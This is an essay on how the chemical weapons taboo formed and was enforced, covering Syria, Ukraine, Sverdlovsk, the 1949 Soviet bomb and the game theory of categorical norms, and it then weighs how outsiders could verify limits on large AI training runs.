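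Chlorine, the more familiar chemical, may have attracted less stigma than sarin, but most chlorine attacks also killed far fewer people, and it was harder to prove what had happened. The formal condemnation eventually covered both chemicals, though nobody proposed restricting Syria's water treatment, which uses chlorine. In 2021, after OPCW investigators had blamed the Syrian air force for sarin and chlorine attacks, the organisation's members took away Syria's voting rights, which they had never done to any country before (the decision is reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Syria begins destroying Assad era chemical weapon materials*).

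The condemnation did not stop Bashar al-Assad's government, which also hid part of its older programme. Since that government fell in 2024, the new authorities have worked with the OPCW to find what is left. In May 2026 they located raw materials and munitions, and later another production facility. The OPCW has verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions it has seen destroyed in Syria since 2014, according to The Algemeiner's *Syria Begins Destroying Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

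### Tear gas in Ukraine

Police in many countries use CS, a common tear gas, and the Convention allows this. It forbids soldiers to use CS as a method of warfare, even though they may legally shoot the same people. The reason is much the same as Schelling's. Allowing "some gas" on a battlefield invites arguments about which gas, and troops who see a cloud coming cannot tell whether it is mild. Tear gas also helps armies to kill. Western intelligence services found that Russian forces were using it to drive Ukrainian soldiers out of their trenches in order to shoot them, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use of riot* (2026).

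OPCW laboratories have repeatedly found the tear gas CS in Ukrainian samples. A February report (OPCW, 2025) describes traces in grenades from a Ukrainian observation post and in the soil and plants where they had lain. In June the organisation confirmed CS in three more alleged incidents but did not identify who was responsible (Arms Control Association, *OPCW Finds More Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine*). Ukraine blames Russia for more than 14,000 uses of munitions containing tear gas or other toxic chemicals since 2022. In a 2025 statement to the OPCW, when its count was still under 11,000, Ukraine said that 2,862 of its servicemen had sought medical care for symptoms of exposure.

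Washington has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a First World War choking agent that farmers use to fumigate soil, and imposed sanctions in 2024. European penalties have grown since. In October 2026 the EU extended its chemical weapons sanctions until 2031. They now freeze the assets of 31 people and six organisations, including some sanctioned over cases outside Ukraine (The Brussels Times' *EU extends sanctions targeting chemical weapons as critical framework set to 2031* (2026)). In November, 34 countries and the EU called on Russia to stop using toxic chemicals and tear gas at the front. That month Russia also failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council for the fourth time in a row, with 46 votes (UNN's *росія вчетверте поспіль не потрапила до Виконавчої ради ОЗХЗ* (2026)).

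The lost seat is the kind of loss of standing that stigma is supposed to bring. But many of the governments that voted against Russia also condemn the invasion, and it is impossible to know how many would have voted the same way over the gas alone. Russia's response is more informative. It denies using illegal munitions and accuses Ukraine of doing so. When Ukraine published a 79-page report on an attack in September 2024, Russia's envoy called its evidence fabricated (Vivdych 2026, *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack*). Russia has not made its defence that tear gas is milder than shrapnel, the argument Germany made for chlorine in 1915. Soldiers at the front may not feel the same shame, though. In 2023 a Russian battalion commander openly claimed to have dropped grenades containing chemical agents on Ukrainian soldiers (University of Navarra, *The use of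 Riot Control Agents*).

The taboo is weaker for chemicals that are familiar and rarely kill by themselves, such as tear gas. Governments condemn its use in war, but the penalties have not stopped it.

### Was gas easy to give up?

Sceptics reply that armies renounced gas because it was a poor weapon. It drifts with the wind, burdens supply lines and loses much of its effect against soldiers with masks and training, which made it easier to defend against than most recent offensive weapons. On this view, states ban only weapons they can do without, and they adopted the moral language later.

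Price and Tannenwald answer that soldiers never agreed on whether gas was useful. Military establishments judged it favourably many times, and there was always a case for using it against a badly protected enemy. The history since 1925 partly supports them. Italy, Iraq and Syria all found gas worth using against people with little protection, and Russia's alleged use of tear gas suggests that even a mild agent helps against men in trenches. An army that refrains from such uses therefore gives up some military advantage.

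Still, a state that renounces gas doesn't give up very much. No great power has had to choose between using gas and losing a major war, and the countries with the strongest armies had the best substitutes for it. Several Arab governments objected on these grounds when the Convention was new, asking why they should renounce chemical weapons while Israel kept its undeclared nuclear ones. Low military value probably helped the ban to spread and to extend from use to possession, but it doesn't explain why states treat gas as shameful, since they have dropped many other mediocre weapons without any sense of disgrace.

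The ban also placed almost no burden on civilian industry, which mattered at least as much. Companies had to file declarations and sometimes let inspectors in, but they could keep making and selling nearly everything they had before. *Fundamental Provisions*, a guide from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC), explains that the Convention even aims to promote free trade in chemicals for peaceful purposes.

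### What chemists never had to be ashamed of

Fritz Haber, the German chemist who directed the gas attack at Ypres, received a Nobel Prize in 1919 for making ammonia from nitrogen in the air, the process behind most modern fertiliser. Scientists in the Allied countries protested against the award because of his work on gas. The ammonia process spread around the world, although armies also needed it to make explosives.

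The same division holds for research today. In July 2026 the EU sanctioned six Russians over work on epibatidine, a poison suspected of contributing to the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in a Russian penal colony, according to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board, in *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1541 of 3 July 2026* (2026). Epibatidine comes from the skin of a frog, and pharmacologists have studied it for years as a possible basis for new painkillers. The sanctions applied to people the EU accused of developing it as a weapon, not to these pharmacologists.

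The taboo on gas thus covers using it as a weapon and, since 1993, making or keeping chemicals for that purpose, but it has never covered the growth of chemistry. The industry is many times larger and more capable than it was in 1915, and each advance has made poisons easier to produce, yet no clause of the Convention limits how fast chemists may improve their methods. This mattered little to people who feared gas, because they feared what an army would do with it. A rule of this kind would be little help to someone who thought the improvement itself was the danger.

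## Why is an act easier to condemn than a degree?

People could condemn the gas attack at Ypres without agreeing on a threshold, because the Germans had either released gas or not. If the diplomats who wrote the Chemical Weapons Convention had tried to limit the growth of chemistry instead, they would have had to decide how fast was too fast and get every government to agree on how fast the industry was growing.

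A distinct act that attracts stigma is usually also rare and visibly harmful, and most countries can give it up without much loss. The use of nuclear weapons has all these features, so it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of another.

### Agreeing on a limit without discussing it

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict* (first published in 1960), imagines two people who can keep $100 if they agree how to divide it. There are 9,999 possible divisions to the nearest cent, so each has to guess which one the other expects. Most people would think of fifty-fifty, but equality is only one of many possible clues. If a sign on the blackboard gave A $80 and B $20, each might correctly expect the other to choose that split. A division can therefore become a focal point, the one each person expects the other to choose, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

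Enemies who want to limit a war can seldom sit down and draft the terms. In the extracts from *Arms and Influence* that Isegoria reprints, Schelling lists some of the rules that "some gas" might have meant. Armies might have used gas only on soldiers, only in defence, only in shells or only after a warning. Any of these rules could have made sense, but unlike "no gas", they would have left each side guessing which one the other had in mind.

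To test the point, Schelling asks readers to imagine each writing down a limit on nuclear weapons, without consulting anyone, and all winning a prize if their answers match. He predicts that people who choose a particular size of bomb or type of target will match few others or none. He admits that this would not prove which limits can survive a real war, but he concludes that such limits must be "qualitative and discrete, rather than quantitative and continuous". One reason is that violations are then easy to recognise. The other is the danger of exceptions, which he also saw in small nuclear weapons.

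Some quantities do have conspicuous points. Schelling allows that enemies might stop at a line of latitude, which marks nothing on the ground but appears on everyone's map. This works because each general can find out which side of the line the troops are on and knows that the other can too. When two governments try to count the dead in another country's civil war, neither can be sure that it can find out the number or that the other can.

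### Two governments and a death toll

*Why norms are categorical* (Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues, 2018) applies this problem to the people who enforce a norm. A country that punishes a government loses trade and friends, and it achieves very little if it acts alone. So each country wants to punish only if it expects others to do the same. Hoffman and Yoeli's book *Hidden Games* (2022) explains the idea for general readers.

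Suppose that two governments are deciding whether to impose sanctions on a third, and that the outcome is worth this much to each of them:

| | The other imposes sanctions | The other holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Impose sanctions** | 4 | 0 |
| **Hold back** | 2 | 3 |

If the chance that the other government will impose sanctions is *x*, then imposing them is worth 4*x* on average, and holding back is worth 2*x* + 3(1 − *x*), or 3 − *x*. The two are equal when *x* is 0.6, so each government will impose sanctions only if it is at least 60 per cent sure that the other will.

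Suppose that a rule forbids using gas, that gas was used in half of the cases that come up, and that two governments' inspectors each independently get the answer wrong 5 per cent of the time. A government whose inspectors report gas can be 95 per cent sure that they are right, in which case the other team has a 95 per cent chance of reporting it too. If they are wrong, the other team still has a 5 per cent chance of making the same mistake. The chance that the other team also reports gas is therefore 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 90.5 per cent. This is well above 60 per cent, so the government imposes sanctions. If its inspectors find nothing, it is equally sure that the other team found nothing, and it holds back. Each government does best by acting on its inspectors' report as long as the other does, so the norm holds.

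Suppose the rule is instead against killing more than 1,000 civilians. Each government makes its own private estimate, which may be wrong by up to 100 in either direction, and neither had any idea of the toll beforehand. If one government's estimate is exactly 1,000, there is a 50 per cent chance that the other's is higher. Sanctions are then worth 2 and holding back is worth 2.5, so it holds back. It needs an estimate of about 1,021 to be 60 per cent sure that the other's exceeds 1,000. But the other government can do the same sum, so it will also wait for 1,021. A government with an estimate of 1,021 is then only 50 per cent sure that the other will impose sanctions, and has to wait for 1,042. Each round of this reasoning raises the threshold by another 21 deaths, and the process never reaches a number where it can stop.

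The threshold falls instead if governments need less than 50 per cent confidence that the other will punish. Suppose they need only 40 per cent. A government that estimates exactly 1,000 deaths is 50 per cent confident, which is more than it needs, so one that estimates 979 will punish too. The threshold then drops to 958 and keeps falling until governments punish regimes that have killed nobody. It stays at 1,000 only if the required confidence is exactly 50 per cent. The supplement to *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, by Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, contains the proof. In their computer simulations, where more successful strategies spread through a population, threshold rules broke down until either nearly everyone always punished or nobody did.

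A referee whom both governments trust can make any threshold workable. If the referee announces that 1,030 civilians have died, both governments know the figure and know that the other has it. Each wants to match the other's response and expects the other to act on the announcement, so their private estimates no longer matter. This works even if the figure is wrong. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of Harvard students who could all agree to wear flip-flops only when the public thermometer in Harvard Square shows 95 degrees Fahrenheit or more. Governments could likewise commit to reviewing all the estimates together at the United Nations.

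Relying on a single enforcer also works, because it doesn't have to wait for others to act. The US Environmental Protection Agency can sue a company for exceeding a pollution limit whether or not anyone else does. Drink-driving laws combine a single enforcer with a public announcement. Blood alcohol is a matter of degree, but the police measure it, a court convicts or acquits, and the public learns only the verdict.

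A norm can also use coarse grades instead of a continuous scale. Suppose two observers rate an offence from one to ten, and each may be one grade out either way. An observer whose rating just reaches the threshold is then two-thirds sure that the other's does too, which is enough to sustain a rule that requires 60 per cent confidence. *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity* reports an experiment in which people judged one another by a norm with three grades, bad, neutral and good. So a norm can have more than two steps, as long as the steps are large compared with the errors people make in reading them.

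### Do people really punish by category?

A simpler explanation is that categories are easier to notice, remember and talk about than quantities. Hoffman and colleagues accept that this plays some part, but argue that categories also persist when the stakes are high and officials have time to think. Their example is Franklin Roosevelt's refusal to use gas at Iwo Jima, which his advisers had argued for. The example is suggestive, but Roosevelt might have had several reasons to refuse.

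Yoeli and colleagues also tested the idea on 501 people in the United States and Canada. Participants read about an imaginary government that had executed between one and ten peaceful protest leaders, or one that had been falsely rumoured to have done so. They judged the government's conduct much more harshly if it had executed one person than if it had executed none, but further executions made no measurable difference. However, each participant saw only one number, and people who strongly condemn one execution have little room left on the scale to judge ten executions more harshly. In another story, a country considered defending an island against invasion, and support for defending it rose slightly with the island's population.

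A second experiment, with 578 people, tested whether people are just bad at responding to numbers. A player chose a die, either fair or loaded in the player's own favour, that put a partner at risk of losing 25 or 50 cents. Some participants could pay to reduce the player's bonus, while others could pay to avoid being the partner. People cared about fairness in both roles, but the size of the possible loss affected how much they would pay to escape more than how much they would pay to punish. The model predicts this because someone avoiding a danger doesn't need to coordinate with others. The difference was modest, and the study was too small to show whether it applied only to the size of the loss.

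Stigma involves both punishing and avoiding. A researcher can turn down a job at a company that has gone a little too far without waiting for colleagues to agree on where the limit is. Driving the company out of business takes many people acting together, and they need a signal they all interpret the same way. When a process is gradual, some people may therefore withdraw their support well before anyone organises against it.

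Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, found that degree matters a good deal when people judge their own side's choices. They asked 1,046 Americans to compare hypothetical strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory. The strikes varied in weapon, chance of success, and whether they would kill "some", "many" or "a massive amount" of people. The number killed influenced support most, but the type of weapon had a separate effect. Offered a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success or a non-nuclear one with a 65 per cent chance, 76 per cent chose the non-nuclear strike. People evidently respond to both the type of weapon and the number killed, at least when the numbers differ as widely as "some" and "a massive amount".

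Condemning a category of acts leaves harm outside it unpunished. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, praised an article by Betcy Jose on the irony of defending the chemical weapons taboo in Syria while tolerating attacks on civilians by other means. Hoffman and colleagues think this criticism misses the logic of the policy. A norm against gas is a poor proxy for one against killing civilians, but governments can sustain it, and it saves some lives.

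### Bodily harm and a short causal chain

In *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink found that international campaigns did best when the issue was legal inequality or bodily harm to vulnerable people, especially where a short, clear causal chain led from someone's decision to the injury. A torturer is obviously guilty, and most people can follow the one further step to the minister who ordered the torture. Activists persuaded the public to blame the World Bank for the effects of projects it paid for. It was harder to persuade people to blame the International Monetary Fund for hunger, because its loan conditions affect what a family eats only through a long series of other people's decisions.

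Clifford Bob disputes how much this explains. In *New human rights issues*, Bob (2009) argues that a few large organisations, such as Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, act as gatekeepers, deciding which wrongs receive attention. His best example is the Dalits, once known as Untouchables, who number about 160 million in India alone. Violence against them is bodily harm with an identifiable culprit, yet international organisations neglected it for decades. Bob offers his account as a framework and does not claim to have proved it. The two views are compatible, since the nature of a harm may determine which campaigns could succeed, and gatekeepers may determine which of those receive attention.

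Campaigners can also reduce a series of causes to a single act. In the 1970s many mothers in poor countries mixed powdered baby milk with dirty water, or diluted it too much to make it last. Poverty, bad plumbing and advertising all contributed to the deaths that followed. A Swiss group titled its pamphlet on the subject "Nestlé Kills Babies". Nestlé sued for libel and won, but a boycott still spread, and in 1981 the World Health Assembly adopted a code on marketing breast-milk substitutes. The stigma attached to the marketing, and hospitals and parents kept using the powder.

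Stigma does not depend on whether the harm comes from a discrete act. The Chisso company released mercury into Minamata Bay in Japan for more than thirty years, and no particular day marked the violation. But one factory had poisoned the people of the nearby fishing villages, and the company's name became a disgrace once doctors had established the link. In contrast, a central bank's decision to raise interest rates is a discrete act, made on a known date by named people. Some people may lose their jobs and even their health as a result, but hardly anyone regards the bankers as killers.

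### When everyone adds a little

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers. Each used to torture one victim by pressing a button a thousand times, and each press made the pain imperceptibly worse. Now each torturer presses a button once, which adds one imperceptible step to the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse. Parfit thinks they still act wrongly, because together they inflict the agony. Most readers probably agree, but it is harder to feel disgust at any one torturer, and they all now have an excuse they lacked before.

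However, people do shame one another over tiny contributions. Passers-by glare at someone who drops a sweet wrapper, even though one wrapper hardly spoils a park. Dropping a wrapper is a visible act, which observers can condemn without working out its share of the mess. A person who pollutes slightly more than the neighbours does nothing so easy to identify. Spread responsibility therefore protects people less when each contribution is itself a recognisable act.

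Blame depends here on the number of contributors, and a discrete act can have many. Some armies have reportedly loaded one rifle in a firing squad with a blank, so that each soldier could believe someone else had fired the fatal shot. The execution was a definite act, but the blank was meant to blur the blame for it. A single company running a gradual process cannot blur the blame in this way.

### Condemning what one uses

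People find it hard to condemn something they rely on, because they would have to give it up and would share in the disgrace. Allison and colleagues suggest that familiarity has a similar effect. They expect Americans to feel little aversion to tear gas or hollow-point bullets in war, since American police use the gas and large shops sell the bullets. They did not test this, but it fits the weak response to tear gas in Ukraine.

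Governments need more confidence to impose sanctions if doing so means losing valuable trade. In the earlier calculation, suppose that a government imposing sanctions also loses trade worth 1, whether or not the other joins in. The confidence each requires then rises from 60 to 80 per cent. If the trade is worth 1.6, it rises to 92 per cent, which is more than the 90.5 per cent that the inspectors could provide. The rule against gas then collapses as well, even though it draws a clear line.

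The best objection is that people often condemn what they benefit from. Many Britons who sweetened their tea with sugar grown by slaves came to oppose slavery, and governments that rely on nuclear weapons denounce others for seeking them. But those governments exempt their own arsenals, so they don't have to give up their weapons. Similarly, many people who eat chicken denounce foie gras, which they rarely eat. How much people have to give up when they condemn a widely used technology depends on how much of it they condemn.

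### Is rarity an advantage?

Rare acts are easier to condemn because few people depend on them and each instance attracts attention, but an act need not be rare to be stigmatized. People shoplift every day, and getting caught is still humiliating. Nuclear explosions were once frequent too, with governments setting off more than 2,000 in tests and averaging more than three a week in 1962. Nuclear attacks have stayed rare partly because they are taboo, so their rarity cannot fully explain the taboo.

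Rarity can even make coordination harder. In the gas example, half of the cases involved a real attack. If only one in a hundred did, and inspectors were still wrong 5 per cent of the time, most reports of gas would be false alarms. A government that received a report would be less than 20 per cent sure that the other government had too, so it would hold back. Inspectors would have to cut their error rate to about half a per cent for it to be two-thirds sure. So a rare act is a good target for punishment only if hardly anyone could mistake something else for it. A nuclear explosion over a city meets that condition, but a small release of chlorine in a war zone may not.

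## What must outsiders be able to observe and prove before they condemn?

Before outsiders can condemn a government for a gas attack, they must detect that something happened, classify it as a violation, and establish who did it with evidence that others accept. If the material is dual-use, like chlorine, they may also have to infer intent. Someone must then make the finding public in a form that other governments believe. A culprit who prevents any one of these steps may escape condemnation.

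### Detecting the first Soviet atomic bomb

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb in Kazakhstan and told nobody, because it did not want to give the United States a reason to speed up its own programme. The Soviet leaders did not know that the Americans could detect a test. Burr (2009) describes the detection from declassified documents. On 3 September an American weather plane carrying special filters flew from Japan to Alaska, and a Geiger counter later found radioactive traces on the filters. This was the American detection system's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111. On 9 September, according to Foreign Policy, the director of the CIA could report only "an abnormal radio-active contamination" in the North Pacific.

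More planes then sampled the air, including British ones north of Scotland, and the US Navy found debris in rainwater. A private contractor and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory analysed the dust separately and agreed. Within three weeks the scientists had concluded that a plutonium bomb had gone off in Asia in the last days of August, and only the Soviet Union could plausibly have built it. On 23 September President Truman announced the explosion in his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), without explaining how he knew. West Point's Modern War Institute writes that even then some senior American officials did not want to believe it.

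When Truman announced in 1949 that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union, he did not accuse anyone of a violation. He said that his government had always taken into account that other nations might develop atomic weapons, and no rule at the time forbade them to. The discovery led American officials to call for much higher military spending, but it brought the Soviet Union no particular disgrace.

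The years of work before the explosion had been much harder to see. In July 1949 American intelligence still thought mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. CIA agents had collected details of East German production of calcium, which the Soviet Union needed to make uranium metal, but the analysts who wrote the estimates ignored this evidence. Three days before Truman's announcement, they were still predicting 1953. They had misjudged the program's gradual progress for years, and learned of their mistake within weeks of the explosion.

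### Anthrax in Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which forbids making germ weapons, and then greatly expanded its programme for making them. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014), testimony to the US Congress, the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Many belonged to Biopreparat, a new civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines.

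In April and May 1979, anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people 1,400 km east of Moscow. Western newspapers heard of the deaths early in 1980, but outsiders could not prove that the outbreak was unnatural. Anthrax had infected livestock in the region since before 1917. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, while American agencies blamed spores from a military laboratory in the city. In 1988, two Soviet doctors who had worked on the epidemic toured the United States and described 79 cases of intestinal anthrax, which people get from eating infected meat. The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson and others who heard them found the account plausible but wanted more evidence.

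Meselson got into Sverdlovsk only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) describes how his team traced the outbreak without the hospital records, which the KGB had confiscated. They used gravestones, pathologists' notes, a list of families who had received compensation, and interviews with relatives. They mapped the probable daytime locations of 66 patients in the first week of April, and 57 were in a narrow strip about 4 km long that ran south from the military laboratory to the edge of the city. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, one of them 50 km away. Five patients who neither lived nor worked in the strip had attended army reserve classes there, beginning on Monday 2 April. Between that day and the first illness, the wind had blown along the line only on 2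 April. This careful study was published fifteen years after the deaths.

Boris Yeltsin, the region's party chief in 1979, had already conceded a military cause. In May 1992 newspapers quoted him as saying that the KGB had admitted it. Western governments had also known more than they said. A senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, and in May 1990 the British and American governments privately confronted Moscow about the programme. A private complaint cannot stigmatize a government, though it may sometimes change what the government does.

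The laboratory's officers said that in 1979 they had been working on a better anthrax vaccine. That kind of answer was hard to refute because Biopreparat did make medicines. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat*, about half its staff worked on new weapons and the other half on cures and antidotes. An inspector who found a room full of anthrax would have had to work out whether it was meant for weapons or for medicine.

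### Naming the culprit in Syria

UN inspectors were already in Damascus to investigate earlier reports of chemical attacks when the Ghouta sarin attack took place in 2013. Within weeks they confirmed the use of sarin, but their mandate did not let them say who had used it. The OPCW, which oversees the ban on chemical weapons, sent a fact-finding mission to Syria in 2014 under the same restriction.

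In 2015 the UN Security Council set up a joint body of the UN and the OPCW to name those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks, partly because only the government flew helicopters, and Islamic State for a mustard gas attack. In October 2017 it blamed the government for that April's sarin attack and chemically linked the sarin to Syria's own stockpile. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the body's mandate, and the body closed in November.

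No country has a veto at the OPCW, and in June 2018 its members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation name culprits itself. Its new team asked whether there were reasonable grounds to believe that someone had carried out an attack, a lower standard than a criminal court applies, and from 2020 it published findings against the Syrian air force. Syria lost its voting rights as a result in 2021, seven years after the first chlorine attacks. The main delay was in finding an institution that could name Syria and that Syria's allies could not shut down; the chemistry was rarely the main obstacle.

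### The arithmetic of false alarms

False alarms about rare acts make it hard for governments to punish together, and they can also mislead an outsider acting alone. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 projects are forbidden, and that a check flags 90 per cent of the forbidden projects but also, by mistake, 5 per cent of the permitted ones. The check would flag 90 forbidden projects and 495 permitted ones, so an outsider who condemned every flagged project would be wrong about 85 per cent of the time.

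False alarms matter more here than missed violations. If the check flagged only 1 permitted project in 10,000, as it might for an event that nobody could mistake, about 99 per cent of flagged projects would be real violations. Independent checks can be nearly as reliable when combined. The last two rows of this table count only the projects that every check flagged.

| Checks, for 10,000 projects of which 100 are forbidden | Forbidden projects flagged | Permitted projects flagged | Chance that a flagged project is forbidden |
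|---|---|---|---|
| One check, 5 per cent false alarms | 90 | 495 | 15 per cent |
| One check, 1 in 10,000 false alarms | 90 | 1 | 99 per cent |
| Two independent checks, each with 5 per cent | 81 | 25 | 77 per cent |
| Three independent checks, each with 5 per cent | 73 | 1 | 98 per cent |

The 1949 detection system worked in much the same way. Only 1 of its first 112 alerts was real, so a single alert was very weak evidence, and Truman had good reason to wait for the laboratories, the British and the Navy. But so much caution also means missing violations, since three checks together let 27 of the 100 forbidden projects through.

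Multiple checks strengthen a case only if their errors are unrelated. Soviet medical, veterinary and legal journals all blamed the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak on tainted meat, as did posters in the city's streets and the Soviet doctors who toured America. These sources all depended on the same government, so an outsider who treated them as independent would have become more confident in a false explanation.

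Mistaken accusations also weaken later ones. The United States and Britain went to war in 2003 over Iraqi weapons that did not exist. Ten years later, when the British parliament voted against striking Syria after the chemical attack on Ghouta, many members had Iraq in mind.

### What outsiders can see of an AI project

The best thing for outsiders to look for is size, because the largest AI training runs need a great deal of compute, the number of operations used to train or run a model. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would keep about 29,000 chips busy for 100 days. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 of these chips at about 130 megawatts, so 29,000 would draw about 38. It also estimates that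 the world had roughly 500 data centres with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so a government with satellites and some knowledge of power grids would have a manageable list of places to look.

Outsiders can also look for evidence in a company's spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts spending on compute and infrastructure by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the total covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training, so outsiders cannot tell from it what any one model cost.

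In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10^26 operations, and that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. Some of these models were the most capable in the world when they came out. Better algorithms had improved the models more than extra compute had. Laboratories usually keep such figures secret from competitors, and Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic founder, acknowledged that publishing them had a downside, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

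This was a mistake about products anyone could buy, and outsiders know even less about models a company keeps for itself. Kaplan's charts included three unreleased models, from August, September and November. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored 186.3 on Anthropic's version of a general index of ability, against 179.4 for the company's best public model. Outsiders learned the scores because Anthropic chose to publish them.

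Copies of a trained model are even harder to count. The model consists of its weights, a long list of numbers that fits on a few hard drives. Someone who steals the weights doesn't need a large training run, and the owner still has the original. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with selected researchers, and within about a week people outside that group were downloading them from the internet.

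Even with good access, people can disagree about what they are seeing. Anthropic's safety policy promises extra measures once AI dramatically speeds up the company's research. That threshold is met when progress runs at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In a filing to investors in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The evaluation group METR published a redacted report after months of investigation inside the company. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from that report that Anthropic had apparently crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the investigation nor saw the full text. Anthropic and Cotra were discussing the same laboratory in the same week and disagreed about whether the threshold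 had been crossed, whereas nobody disputed that the 1949 bomb had exploded once laboratories had analyzed the dust.

A single number would not necessarily settle such disputes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan objects that this measure leaves out whatever the later stages add. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 but scored 137 on the index of ability, while o3 scored 149, so a limit on loss would have applied to the weaker model first. Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse while losing almost nothing, because no customer pays for a better loss.

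### Could inspectors do better?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue that governments can verify limits on training because AI chips are expensive and specialised, few companies make them, and advanced training takes thousands of them. Under their draft treaty, inspectors would track new chips from the factory and find the existing ones. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored site.

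Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent ways to check what large groups of chips are doing. Security features inside the chips could log their work, devices on the network could intercept the data that passes between them, and sensors could compare their power use with the declared activity. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews with staff and spying. As the table of false alarms suggests, this independence is valuable, since a cheat would have to fool all six. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually be confident in such a system, but that cheats could probably get round the hardware methods until engineers have done much more work on them. The methods that rely on people could start sooner, but they depend on how many accomplices a cheat has and how loyal those accomplices are. Biopreparat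 employed thousands of people, and it ran for sixteen years before a senior employee defected.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that willing companies report regularly on how they use their compute, with independent auditors checking the reports. They admit that the basic version would fail against a company determined to cheat, but estimate that further measures could cut the error to about 6 per cent.

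Hiding a very large project would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. The reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, so a state could power a secret data centre without drawing on the public grid. Some people have suggested putting one under the sea, though *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) leaves open whether anyone could build one there at the scale advanced training requires.

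Sceptics worry more about projects that no longer need to be large. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) thought that governments could probably see one another's AI projects fairly well as long as training took many thousands of chips, but warned that this might change. The day after Kaplan's disclosure, a forum user called backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called it really bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models had used about 3 × 10^26 operations and that newer methods had made training three times as efficient, so matching those models would still take 10^26. Both figures are outside guesses, and guesses of this kind had just turned out to be too high.

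If inspectors respond by looking for smaller projects, they run into the problem of false alarms again. A run of 10^25 operations needs about 2,900 H100s and 4 megawatts, and many ordinary data centres are that big. If the lower limit brings in so many harmless projects that only 1 in 1,000 is forbidden, the check whose alarms were right 15 per cent of the time will be right less than 2 per cent of the time. So inspectors could probably establish that nobody is running an enormous undeclared project, which would be useful, but they would have much more trouble showing what a clever team had achieved with a modest one.

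The Modern War Institute's article goes further, suggesting that probably nothing will reveal superintelligence the way air filters revealed the Soviet bomb. Rival governments may be unable to tell when one of them has achieved it, and people may only gradually accept that it exists, after arguing about it for some time. Compute checks don't remove this difficulty, because they measure the computing power that went into a model rather than the capabilities people fear.

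### What was the training run for?

An observer who knew everything about a training run might still not know its purpose. The same run can produce a model that answers customers' questions and writes the code for its successor. A company that keeps its strongest model to itself may be preparing to try to build superintelligence, or it may think the model is too dangerous to sell.

In one respect, intent is easier to establish at AI companies than it was at Biopreparat, because several of them say openly that they want to build AI that surpasses people at all intellectual work. But outsiders can't tell from a company's overall aim which of its thousands of training runs to object to, and a company that began to suffer for its ambition could stop mentioning it and carry on as before.

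The auditors Dean and Larsen describe would classify a company's compute by use, so they would not have to guess at motives. In one example, research to make models more capable takes 66 per cent. After the company agrees to slow down, that share falls to 20 per cent, and serving customers takes 51 per cent. Outsiders could reasonably criticise a company over such a share, but it would still be hard for many people to agree on how much is too much.

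A rule can also leave out intent. When India described its 1974 nuclear test as peaceful, other governments did not have to decide whether India was sincere. Several of the main suppliers of nuclear technology responded by tightening their exports, on the grounds that a peaceful device and a bomb are practically the same. They could ignore India's motive because the explosion was unmistakable and few people had any use for a peaceful one. Millions of people use the products of AI training runs, so a rule that ignored a run's purpose would condemn those products too.

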